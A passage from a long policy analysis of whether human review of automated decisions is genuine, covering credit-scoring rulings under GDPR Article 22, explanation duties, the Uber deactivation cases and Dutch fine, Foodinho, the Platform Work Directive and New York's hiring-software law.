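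None of these three laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, or requires insurers to report review times or caseloads. California's deadlines for insurers' decisions protect patients from delay but also give insurers a reason to hurry. The audit powers in California and Texas let regulators request evidence of the doctors' work, but regulators have to think to ask for it.

The duty to consider a patient's history is easier to check than a duty to give a claim enough thought. If the history is in an electronic record and the logs show that the doctor never opened it, the insurer needs to explain how the doctor considered it.

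State laws also have limited reach. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to run the plan. ERISA generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law, and the federal Labor Department oversees them. An employee in such a plan may have to rely on the plan's own terms for any right to a doctor's review.

A caseload report would help where state law does apply, but insurers could make the numbers look better without improving the review. If Cigna had spread its 300,000 denials over 100 doctors and 40 working days, each doctor would have had 75 a day, or 6.4 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day, but could still have approved all 75 denials in two clicks. A regulator would need the time spent on each claim as well as the number of claims per doctor. Cigna, at least, could easily supply the number per doctor, since it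 already counted PxDx cases for its doctors' monthly scorecards.

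## Credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

Cigna both ran the software and employed the doctors who signed the denials. In consumer lending, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan, so each can say the other made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. According to the judgment, a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection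 authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

### When a score is a decision

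In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover a score, that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and that a low score affected people significantly because banks nearly always followed it. The court also found that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

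SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided one. That court already had doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

Once the score counts as the decision, a signature added later cannot make it less automated, so the CJEU did not have to find out what bank employees did with the score. Their behaviour still matters in one respect, because a bank whose staff often depart from the score may not be drawing on it "strongly".

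The CJEU took that word from the Wiesbaden court's question and never defined it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on that court's description of how banks behave. Refusing almost everyone with a low score is evidently enough. It is unclear whether refusing 80% of them would be enough, or what happens if the bank also considers income.

The refusal rate among low scorers is a poor measure of how much the score influences decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Many may also have had low incomes, and a loan officer who never saw the scores might have refused 900. If the bank uses a cut-off, a better test is to compare applicants just above and just below it. With a cut-off of 50, applicants who score 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so if the bank refuses 95% of the first group and 15% of the second, the score must explain most of the difference.

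Applying this test requires the lender's records, which the scoring agency may not have. Whether an agency is making automated decisions depends on how lenders use its scores, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. An agency could ask lenders to promise that they do not rely heavily on its scores, but the promise would be worth little without figures to support it.

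It is also unsettled whether the ruling covers a company whose own employees approve its software's output. Mike's *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026) argues that it does, and that nominal review afterwards makes no difference. On that reading, the Polish job centres' profiles would probably have counted as automated decisions, since counsellors changed only 0.58% of them. But the CJEU's warning about circumvention concerned three parties, and a company that both calculates the score and makes the decision can explain both, so a court could limit the ruling to cases like SCHUFA's.

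National authorities have looked at review inside a single organisation. Mike describes a Portuguese decision from 2021 about software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely they were to be cheating. The university said that professors made the final decision. The authority replied that professors with no criteria for interpreting the scores might approve the system's results as a rule. It could object before the software was in use, without logs or overrule rates, because the missing instructions were evidence enough. In the same year, the Spanish authority accepted that employees at Caixabank used independent judgment in credit decisions, so Article 22 did not apply. (It still fined the bank €6 million over transparency and consent.)

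### What an explanation can expose

A duty to give reasons is an indirect test of human review. Someone who weighed a case should be able to name the facts that decided it, and an inspector can check that answer against the file. A reviewer who cannot explain the outcome probably did not decide it, though an experienced loan officer may judge well but explain badly, or may have forgotten the case.

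The reasons also have to address the individual case. Mike cites the legal scholar Hubková, who distinguishes explaining how a system works from justifying a decision. A bank can accurately describe how its model weighs income and debt without giving any reason for refusing a particular applicant.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet then told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that implied very good credit, which did not match the refusal. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was untrue.

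In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula or a list of every step is not enough, because few people could understand it. Telling them how different data would have changed the result may be enough. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK.

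The words "actually applied" rule out a merely plausible explanation. But an applicant usually cannot tell whether an explanation is true, so someone needs access to the real process. An expert appointed by the Vienna court suggested comparing CK's score with others that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after. The CJEU held that a company that claims trade secrecy or other customers' privacy must give the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

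CK fought for years over a €10 phone contract before she got this protection, and few people would do the same. An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a better explanation, but the office responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough, even though it had told her nothing more.

Regulators can act for several customers at once. In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had refused credit cards to several people with good credit. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the customers had asked why and received inadequate answers. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced substantially because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. The Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 over a similar refusal, as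 IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* reports.

In such cases, the authority can compare the company's answer with what the law requires, without having to prove that an employee failed to look at a file. But the Hamburg company's decisions were fully automated, so its case did not test this approach against a company that claimed human review.

It is harder to make such companies explain their decisions, because the GDPR's explicit right to an explanation of the logic covers decisions that are solely automated. Mike reports that national courts disagree about whether it also covers other decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would narrow this gap for high-risk systems, which include many credit-scoring tools. According to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), Article 86 can cover decisions outside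 Article 22 of the GDPR and requires an explanation of the AI's role. The company would then have to state who or what made the decision, and an inspector could check that statement.

### The Dutch draft on explanations

The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance in April 2026 on what an explanation should contain. A person who asks about a decision should be told which data affected it, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores and how the data led to the outcome, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Organisations should avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear.

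PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives an example from the draft. A lender should tell an applicant that the size of the loan he requested had the most impact on the refusal, not that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The draft also describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Such an explanation can expose discrimination that a list of factors might hide.

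The authority thinks that no existing technique explains the decisions of some complex models, including large neural networks, well enough. Before using such a model, an organisation has to work out whether it will be able to explain the results. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) takes this to mean that organisations using opaque models are unlikely to meet their duties.

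The consultation closed on 26 May. The authority planned to publish the final guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

### American refusal notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant refused credit in the United States to the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a machine decided. Lenders usually give these reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders do not have to explain why a factor predicts default.

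The government supplies a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but ticking the closest reason is not enough if that reason is inaccurate. For instance, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A separate law requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose the main factors that lowered it, but listing those factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

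The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In May 2022, it told lenders that they must give precise reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains. In September 2023, it gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of her profession. Telling her that she had "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender thought her profession affected her future earnings.

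The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", although agency staff should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The circulars explained the law and did not create new duties, so the statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) adds that state regulators, courts and people suing lenders may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

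Under the American rule, a lender cannot avoid giving reasons by pretending that a person decided. But the rule does not require human review, so a fully automated lender complies if its notices are accurate. To enforce a delegation cap, a legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring reasons for every decision and a statement of who or what made it.

### One refusal with three possible reasons

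Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €12,000 over five years at 8% interest, which would cost her €243 a month. She takes home €2,600 a month, pays €900 in rent and spends €350 on existing debts. Her credit score is 41, below the bank's cut-off of 50, mostly because of an unpaid phone bill. She has attached a receipt showing she has since paid it. The bank refuses the loan and tells her that a loan officer made the decision.

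A boilerplate reason such as "You do not meet our lending criteria" would fit any refusal, so it can't show whether the officer read her application. But the bank breaches American law by not giving a specific reason, and a regulator can spot that breach from the letter alone.

The bank might instead give a reason based on the score: "Your score of 41 is below our minimum of 50, mainly because of an unpaid phone bill." This is evidence that the bank relied on the score, and similar letters in its other refusals would support a claim that it drew strongly on the score. The letter also suggests that nobody opened the receipt. If there had been no receipt, the same letter would be consistent with either careful review or none. The applicant does now know which error to correct.

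A case-specific reason could read: "We accept that you have paid the phone bill. But after rent and debts, including this loan, you would have €1,107 a month, and we require €1,200 for a household of two." The calculation is:

€2,600 − €900 − €350 − €243 = €1,107

The letter shows that whoever or whatever wrote it had the receipt and the applicant's budget. It also makes testable claims. Her budget leaves room for payments of €150 a month, enough for a loan of about €7,400, so she could apply for that amount and see whether she gets it. A regulator could look for similar households that got loans despite having less than €1,200 left.

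But software can read a receipt and subtract, so even this letter does not prove that a person reviewed the application. It also doesn't prove that the budget was the original reason for the refusal, because the officer may have seen that the phone bill was no longer a problem and looked for another justification. A regulator could check for this by collecting cases in which reviewers rejected the score's main reason and counting how many ended in approval. If almost none did, the reviewers were probably defending the software's result.

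### When a language model writes the reasons

Detailed refusal letters used to be expensive. If a bank refuses 3,000 applications a day and each letter takes an employee four minutes to write, the letters take 200 hours of work. Even a bank that skipped the review had to pay someone to look at the file and write the letter. A language model can write the letters from the file and the outcome. At an assumed €0.02 each, all 3,000 would cost €60. Online platforms in the EU, which owe users reasons when they remove content, face the same temptation to generate reasons without a human review.

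The value of a good letter as evidence depends on how much more often real review produces one than nominal sign-off does:

value = P(good letter, given real review) / P(good letter, given nominal sign-off)

Suppose 90% of real reviews lead to a good letter, compared with 30% of nominal ones when employees have to write the letters themselves. A good letter then triples the odds that someone reviewed the case. If a language model helps 90% of nominal reviews produce a good letter too, the letter is no longer evidence either way.

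Under the Dutch draft, a language model's account of its own answer does not count as an explanation. PPC Land repeats the draft's example of a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation supports the answer but does not describe how the model produced it. A refusal letter based on the file and the outcome has the same flaw, whether a model or an employee writes it.

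One remedy is to have reviewers record their reasons before they see the software's output. The reviewer reads the application and enters a provisional decision with the main reasons for it. The system locks the entry and then shows the score. The reviewer can change the decision, but has to state which new fact justified the change. Disagreeing with the software takes no extra writing, whereas caseworkers using the Home Office's immigration tool have to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the tool.

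Suppose the software would refuse 1,000 applications, and reviewers provisionally approve 200 of them but switch 190 of those to refusals after seeing its output. The final overrule rate is 1%, which on its own could mean that the software is excellent. But the locked entries show that reviewers abandoned 95% of their disagreements with it. Some of those changes may be sound, since the score can reflect missed payments that the applicant left out, and the stated reasons would help an inspector tell which ones are.

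Some respondents to a Dutch consultation on human intervention thought that an algorithm should not give the reviewer a final decision at all and that people should step in earlier, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the Dutch authority's summary of the responses. Respondents also suggested control questions to stop reviewers from approving cases out of habit.

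Having reviewers record their reasons before they see the score takes as long as deciding the case without software, which removes much of the saving. An organisation could limit this to a random 5% of cases. But reviewers would notice that the score was missing and might take more care, so the sample could overstate how carefully they usually work. Reviewers could also paste the application into a chatbot and copy its reasons. An employer can block this on work computers, but not on a reviewer's own phone.

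Another check is to rerun the software with the stated reason removed. In the loan example, an inspector could mark the phone bill as paid. If the score rises from 41 to only 44, still below the cut-off, the unpaid bill was not enough to explain the refusal. The test can catch a misleading reason no matter who wrote it. But it can also mislead when two problems would each have been enough for a refusal, because removing one leaves the refusal in place even though both were real reasons. It also works only on software, since nobody can rerun a loan officer's judgment.

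An inspector can, however, question the loan officer. Jeffrey Stephan's foreclosure papers looked complete, but lawyers learned how he signed them by questioning him under oath. The inspector could arrive unannounced, pick some of the previous day's refusals and give the officer the files without the letters. The officer would have to say which facts decided each case and what would have changed the outcome. At ten minutes a case, 20 cases take over three hours, so this is practical only for samples. It also works best soon after the decision, because even a careful officer who handles 70 cases a day will forget most of them. But if the officer cannot reconstruct any of the reasons in detailed letters sent the day before, a language model or someone else probably wrote the letters.

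## Uber and the data protection authorities

The dispute over Uber drivers' closed accounts was about whether any person had decided to close them. Between 2018 and 2020, Uber permanently closed some accounts because it believed the drivers had committed fraud. Four of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. They argued that software had made the decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits.

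### One explanation, accepted in 2021 and rejected in 2023

Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that a risk team in Kraków then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In March 2021 the district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" and ruled against the drivers.

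The court did not test Uber's description of its team. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that an uncontested statement counts as proven in Dutch civil cases, and the drivers had not contested this one. The paper calls the case "clear-cut" because a whole team took the decisions. But Uber had only described what the team was supposed to do, and the drivers had little basis for contesting that description because they had never dealt with the team's members and could not see its records.

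The same court reached the opposite result in another case that spring. It found that software alone had dismissed a different group of drivers and ordered Uber to reinstate them within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber did not appear in court, so this time nobody contested the drivers' account. Neither ruling is good evidence of what happened in Kraków.

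The four drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of them. It found that Uber had not shown the reviewers' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*). Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review".

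The fourth driver lost. He did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

### Who had to prove what

In Dutch civil law, whoever relies on a fact normally has to prove it, but the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Zwenne (2023), in *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG*, compares the two rules and asks whether the appeal court partly reversed the burden of proof in its Uber ruling. Three weeks before that ruling, the district court had held in a case against Facebook that the company must prove its data processing lawful, noting that Facebook held most of the relevant facts.

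In the Uber case, the drivers had to show that losing their accounts seriously affected them, which was easy because Uber had ended their contracts and cut off their income. They also had to show that software had evaluated them. Uber did not properly dispute this, and its own privacy notice listed deactivation for fraud as an example of automated decision-making. Uber then had to explain what its employees had contributed, and it could not do so convincingly.

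This makes nominal sign-off much easier to challenge. In the American cases, the homeowners and debtors had to get testimony or timestamps from the other side to show that nobody had read the papers. Under the appeal court's approach, a company loses if it keeps no record of what its reviewers did.

The standard for the company is low, though. An interview shows that someone spoke to the driver, but the interviewer may have had no power to change the outcome, or may have already decided. At €30 an hour, a 15-minute call costs €7.50. A company that wanted to avoid Article 22 could add a call to every case and keep following the software.

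The call would also weaken the driver's right to an explanation. The appeal court held that the right to know the logic behind a decision applies only if the decision is solely automated, and refused the fourth driver's request. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because software can be crucial even when a person takes the final decision. The reading also denies drivers an explanation of the software that they may need to show that the person merely followed it.

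### Paying by the day to keep the logic secret

The court ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors had led to the decisions and roughly how much weight each had carried. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court said these concerns could not justify withholding everything.

In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. It owed them €584,000, with another €4,000 for each further day, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records. The total represents 146 days of delay:

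€584,000 / €4,000 = 146

The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent more information about the human review that the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic, but nothing useful about the software. Uber also argued again that people had made the decisions. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model, and she refused to cap the payments.

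Daily payments suit this kind of order because they keep growing until the company answers. They also go to the drivers, which gives people a reason to return to court when a company ignores a ruling. But obtaining these payments for two people took three years of litigation.

### The French complaint and the €825 million fine

In a separate case in 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads such cases, so the complaint moved to the Netherlands. The CNIL helped with the checks and the analysis of the evidence, and later examined the draft decision, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026).

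On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. It found that software had closed drivers' accounts and that Uber had not told drivers enough about this, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises. The fine covers three practices:

- temporary deactivation on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare
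- temporary deactivation for low customer ratings
- permanent deactivation for persistently low ratings

The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The GDPR's ceiling is 4% of turnover, so the most it could have imposed was:

€44.5 billion × 0.04 = €1.78 billion

The actual fine is about 46% of that, or 1.85% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The published decision does not say how much was for automating the decisions and how much for failing to inform drivers. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far.

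Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber is also contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million that arose from the same French complaint. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. A company deciding whether to break the law would therefore expect to pay less than the announced fine, and to pay it years later.

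### Uber's reply and the 126 drivers

Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that the authority had looked at "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal. It said the fraud suspensions were usually brief. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also said it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the Dutch finding on low ratings.

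Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, paraphrases Uber as saying that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This implies that it once did, which is hard to reconcile with that denial, though the paraphrase may not reflect exactly what Uber said.

To show how few people the practice had affected, Uber said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count covers only one year out of five and leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published a total, as The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* points out, so nobody outside the case can calculate the fine per affected driver.

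The small number of cases also weakens Uber's position because cost was no obstacle to having a person decide them. At €30 an hour, an hour of an employee's time on each of the 126 cases would have cost €3,780 for the year. Cost may have been an obstacle for the fraud suspensions, if there were many more of them.

### A fine for having no reviewer

The Dutch authority objected to what the CNIL calls "the complete absence of human intervention". It did not have to decide whether a reviewer had enough time or independence, because it found that there was no reviewer. The fine therefore does not show how a regulator would treat nominal sign-off. Neither does Hamburg's fine over refused credit cards, which also concerned fully automated decisions.

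The list of practices also omits permanent closure for fraud. Uber claimed that two employees made those decisions, but the appeal court found their review symbolic. The only European ruling against Uber on nominal sign-off thus remains the one three drivers won in 2023, which rests on Uber's failure to explain itself. No authority has published findings on how long the Kraków team spent on a case or how often it cleared a driver.

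IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects regulators and courts to look to Uber's appeal for guidance on when human review is real. The appeal might provide some if Uber produces evidence that people reviewed the account closures for low ratings, because the judges would then have to decide whether that review was enough. If the parties argue only about whether anyone was involved, the ruling will give little guidance on companies that employ someone to click "approve".

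### The Dutch guidance on human intervention

The Dutch authority's guidance goes further than its enforcement. In March 2025 it published draft guidance on meaningful human intervention for comment. Under the draft, reviewers need real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it.

It groups its questions to organisations under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Some concern the reviewer, who has to understand the system's limits and be able to consider facts it left out. Others concern working conditions, since time pressure or a confusing screen can push a reviewer towards the software's answer. The organisation also has to decide when a person steps in, who is responsible for the arrangement and how to check that it keeps working.

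The Dutch approach covers more than the European guidelines of 2018, which focus on the reviewer's authority, competence and access to the data. A reviewer can have all three and still approve everything because the screen shows a red "fraud" label before any of the evidence. Under the Dutch approach, an inspector could object to the screen without showing that a particular reviewer was careless.

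The draft gives no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or expected overrule rate. That is reasonable for guidance that covers both welfare claims and fraud alerts, but it lets a company answer every question in its own favour. Uber could have described the Kraków team as trained, authorised to disagree and bound by a protocol, which is roughly what it told the court in 2021. To make the answers useful, an inspector has to ask for figures such as how many cases each reviewer handled and how many drivers the team cleared.

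### Italy's fines on Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the food delivery company Glovo. Both cases began without a formal complaint from riders.

The first fine, €2.6 million in 2021, followed a round of inspections of delivery companies. Foodinho's software assigned orders and gave riders a score that determined who could book the best shifts first. The Garante found that the company had not properly explained the system, checked that its results were accurate, or given riders a way to reach a person and contest a decision.

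The second case began with news reports about a rider who died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. The next day, the company sent him an automated message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms. The Garante opened an investigation, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for misusing the data of more than 35,000 riders. The violations included tracking riders' location when they were not working. Three years after the first fine, riders still had no proper way to get a human to reconsider decisions by the scoring and order systems. The Garante also ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or closes an account.

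In the Italian case, the main problem with the automated decisions was that riders could not get a person to review them afterwards, while in the Dutch Uber case, no person had looked at the decision beforehand. Neither authority had to assess a reviewer who was present but inattentive.

Foodinho's second fine came to about €143 per rider, and it covered several other violations too:

€5,000,000 / 35,000 ≈ €143

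At €30 an hour, that pays for less than five hours of human review per rider. A company that makes many decisions about each rider over several years might save more than that by skipping the reviews, even if it expects to be caught.

### Account closures that only a person may decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, reserves this kind of decision for humans. It covers people who find work through a digital platform, whether employed or self-employed. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their contract or account, or to do them equivalent harm, must be "taken by a human being".

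Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent or contracts. It also covers suspensions, however brief, so all three practices for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would break it. The drawback is that a platform that suspects at 3 a.m. that a stranger is driving under someone else's account needs an employee on duty to block the account.

A platform could still try to comply by having someone click to approve each decision without reviewing it. The directive makes this harder by requiring platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated systems effectively. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Polish job centre counsellors, who feared trouble if they changed a profile, had no comparable protection. The staffing requirement gives inspectors a legal basis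 for comparing the number of account closures with the hours available to review them, although it doesn't set a specific number of staff.

The platform must also give written reasons by the day a closure takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. At least every two years, it must evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, involving their representatives and sharing the results with them. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's ceiling.

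Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and in August they were still working on it, according to IO+. Where a country is late, workers generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, but they can still rely on Article 22.

### Changes to Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have weakened that fallback by turning Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which a company may fully automate a decision. One condition is that the decision is necessary for a contract, and the proposal would have allowed a decision to meet this condition even if a person could have made it instead.

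PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have been different under this text. Uber could have argued that closing fraudulent accounts was necessary for its contracts with drivers, and the fact that staff could have closed them would no longer have counted against it. But it would still have had to tell drivers about the automation and offer them human intervention afterwards, so the finding that it failed to inform them would probably stand.

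The proposal would also let more companies automate openly, so they would be less tempted to fake a human review. But drivers would lose their income first, and a person would review the decision later only if the driver asked. For someone who lives on weekly earnings, that is a serious loss even if the reviewer eventually decides in their favour.

The proposal has not become law, and the member states' draft compromise left out the change, so the original Article 22 still applies.

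Britain has already adopted a similar change. Articles 22A to 22D let organisations leave most significant decisions to software if they inform people, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British driver in the position of the three who won in Amsterdam would now have to argue that Uber had not provided these safeguards, because the automation would no longer be unlawful in itself under British law.

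The rules on closing accounts also do not cover the decisions that software makes about drivers all day. In a 2026 class action, described in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by automating pay and ride allocation. By the preliminary estimate of the foundation's own economists, 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. If the foundation wins, Uber will need a lawful exception or a different system, because a person could not review each ride offer in the seconds before a driver accepts it.

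### What an authority can find without a complaint

Data protection authorities can investigate without a complaint. The GDPR lets them demand information, audit a company and enter its premises, and Italy's inspections of delivery firms have found violations this way. But the Dutch authority's last three fines on Uber, which total about €1.12 billion, all stem from one complaint from France. Without the drivers and the organisation that represented them, the authority might never have investigated.

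Complaints also don't reliably show where sign-off is nominal, because drivers, like Cigna's patients, cannot see whether anyone reviewed their case. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention when a system makes a decision about them.

Data protection authorities have limited capacity to investigate on their own initiative. In July 2026 the European authorities jointly warned that growing numbers of complaints were straining their resources. Fines are also rare in the Netherlands, which imposed them in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to figures that PPC Land cites. This suggests that a company could reasonably expect to avoid a fine, but it doesn't measure the chance of catching a company that breaks Article 22, because the cases cover every kind of data protection problem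 and many need no fine.

An inspector can fairly easily detect a complete absence of reviewers by asking for a sample of closed accounts and the user name behind each closure. If the entry shows a system process and no employee, and the account closed a second after the driver's rating fell below a threshold, the company can hardly argue that a person reviewed the decision. An authority could request such a sample from every large platform each year, much as Britain's regulator has questioned employers about hiring software.

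When the log does show an employee, the inspector needs the evidence from earlier cases, such as time per case and overrule rates. Uber's two-person rule offers another measure, which is how often the two reviewers disagreed. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers, 200 of them wrongly. Each reviewer recognises half of the wrong flags, independently of the other, and neither clears a real fraudster:

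| | Reviewers work independently | Second copies the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both clear the innocent driver | 50 | 100 |
| Reviewers disagree | 100 | 0 |
| Both approve closing the account | 50 | 100 |

Both reviewers must agree to close an account, so independent review cuts the number of innocent drivers who lose their accounts from 100 to 50. It also leaves 100 disagreements in the records. If a team has handled thousands of flags without its reviewers ever disagreeing, either the software is almost always right or the second reviewer adds nothing. The inspector can find out which by having someone recheck a sample of the closed accounts.

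The test works only if the system records each vote separately and hides the first from the second reviewer. If a company logs only the joint decision, the inspector has no individual votes to count. After the 2023 ruling, the missing records should count against the company in a Dutch court, but an authority has to ask for the records first. In Uber's case, the authority would also have had to look abroad, since the drivers who complained worked in France, the headquarters were in Amsterdam and the reviewers were in Kraków. Dutch inspectors cannot enter a Polish office on their own authority, so an unannounced visit to the risk team would have needed the Polish authority's help.

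## Hiring software, self-reporting in New York and inspection in Britain

An authority has to know which organisations let software make decisions before it can ask them for logs. New York City expects employers to report this themselves. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law does not cap the number of decisions software may make, but an employer can avoid its duties the same way it could avoid a delegation cap, by saying that a person decides. This is possible because the duties apply only when software has enough influence over a hiring decision.

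### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It applies to early screening as well as to the final choice. An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
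- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. (They can ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to offer one.)

The auditor compares how often the tool favours each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

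Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and places 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

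### How an employer can exempt itself

The final rule defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer is covered only if it does one of these things:

- relies solely on the software's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment

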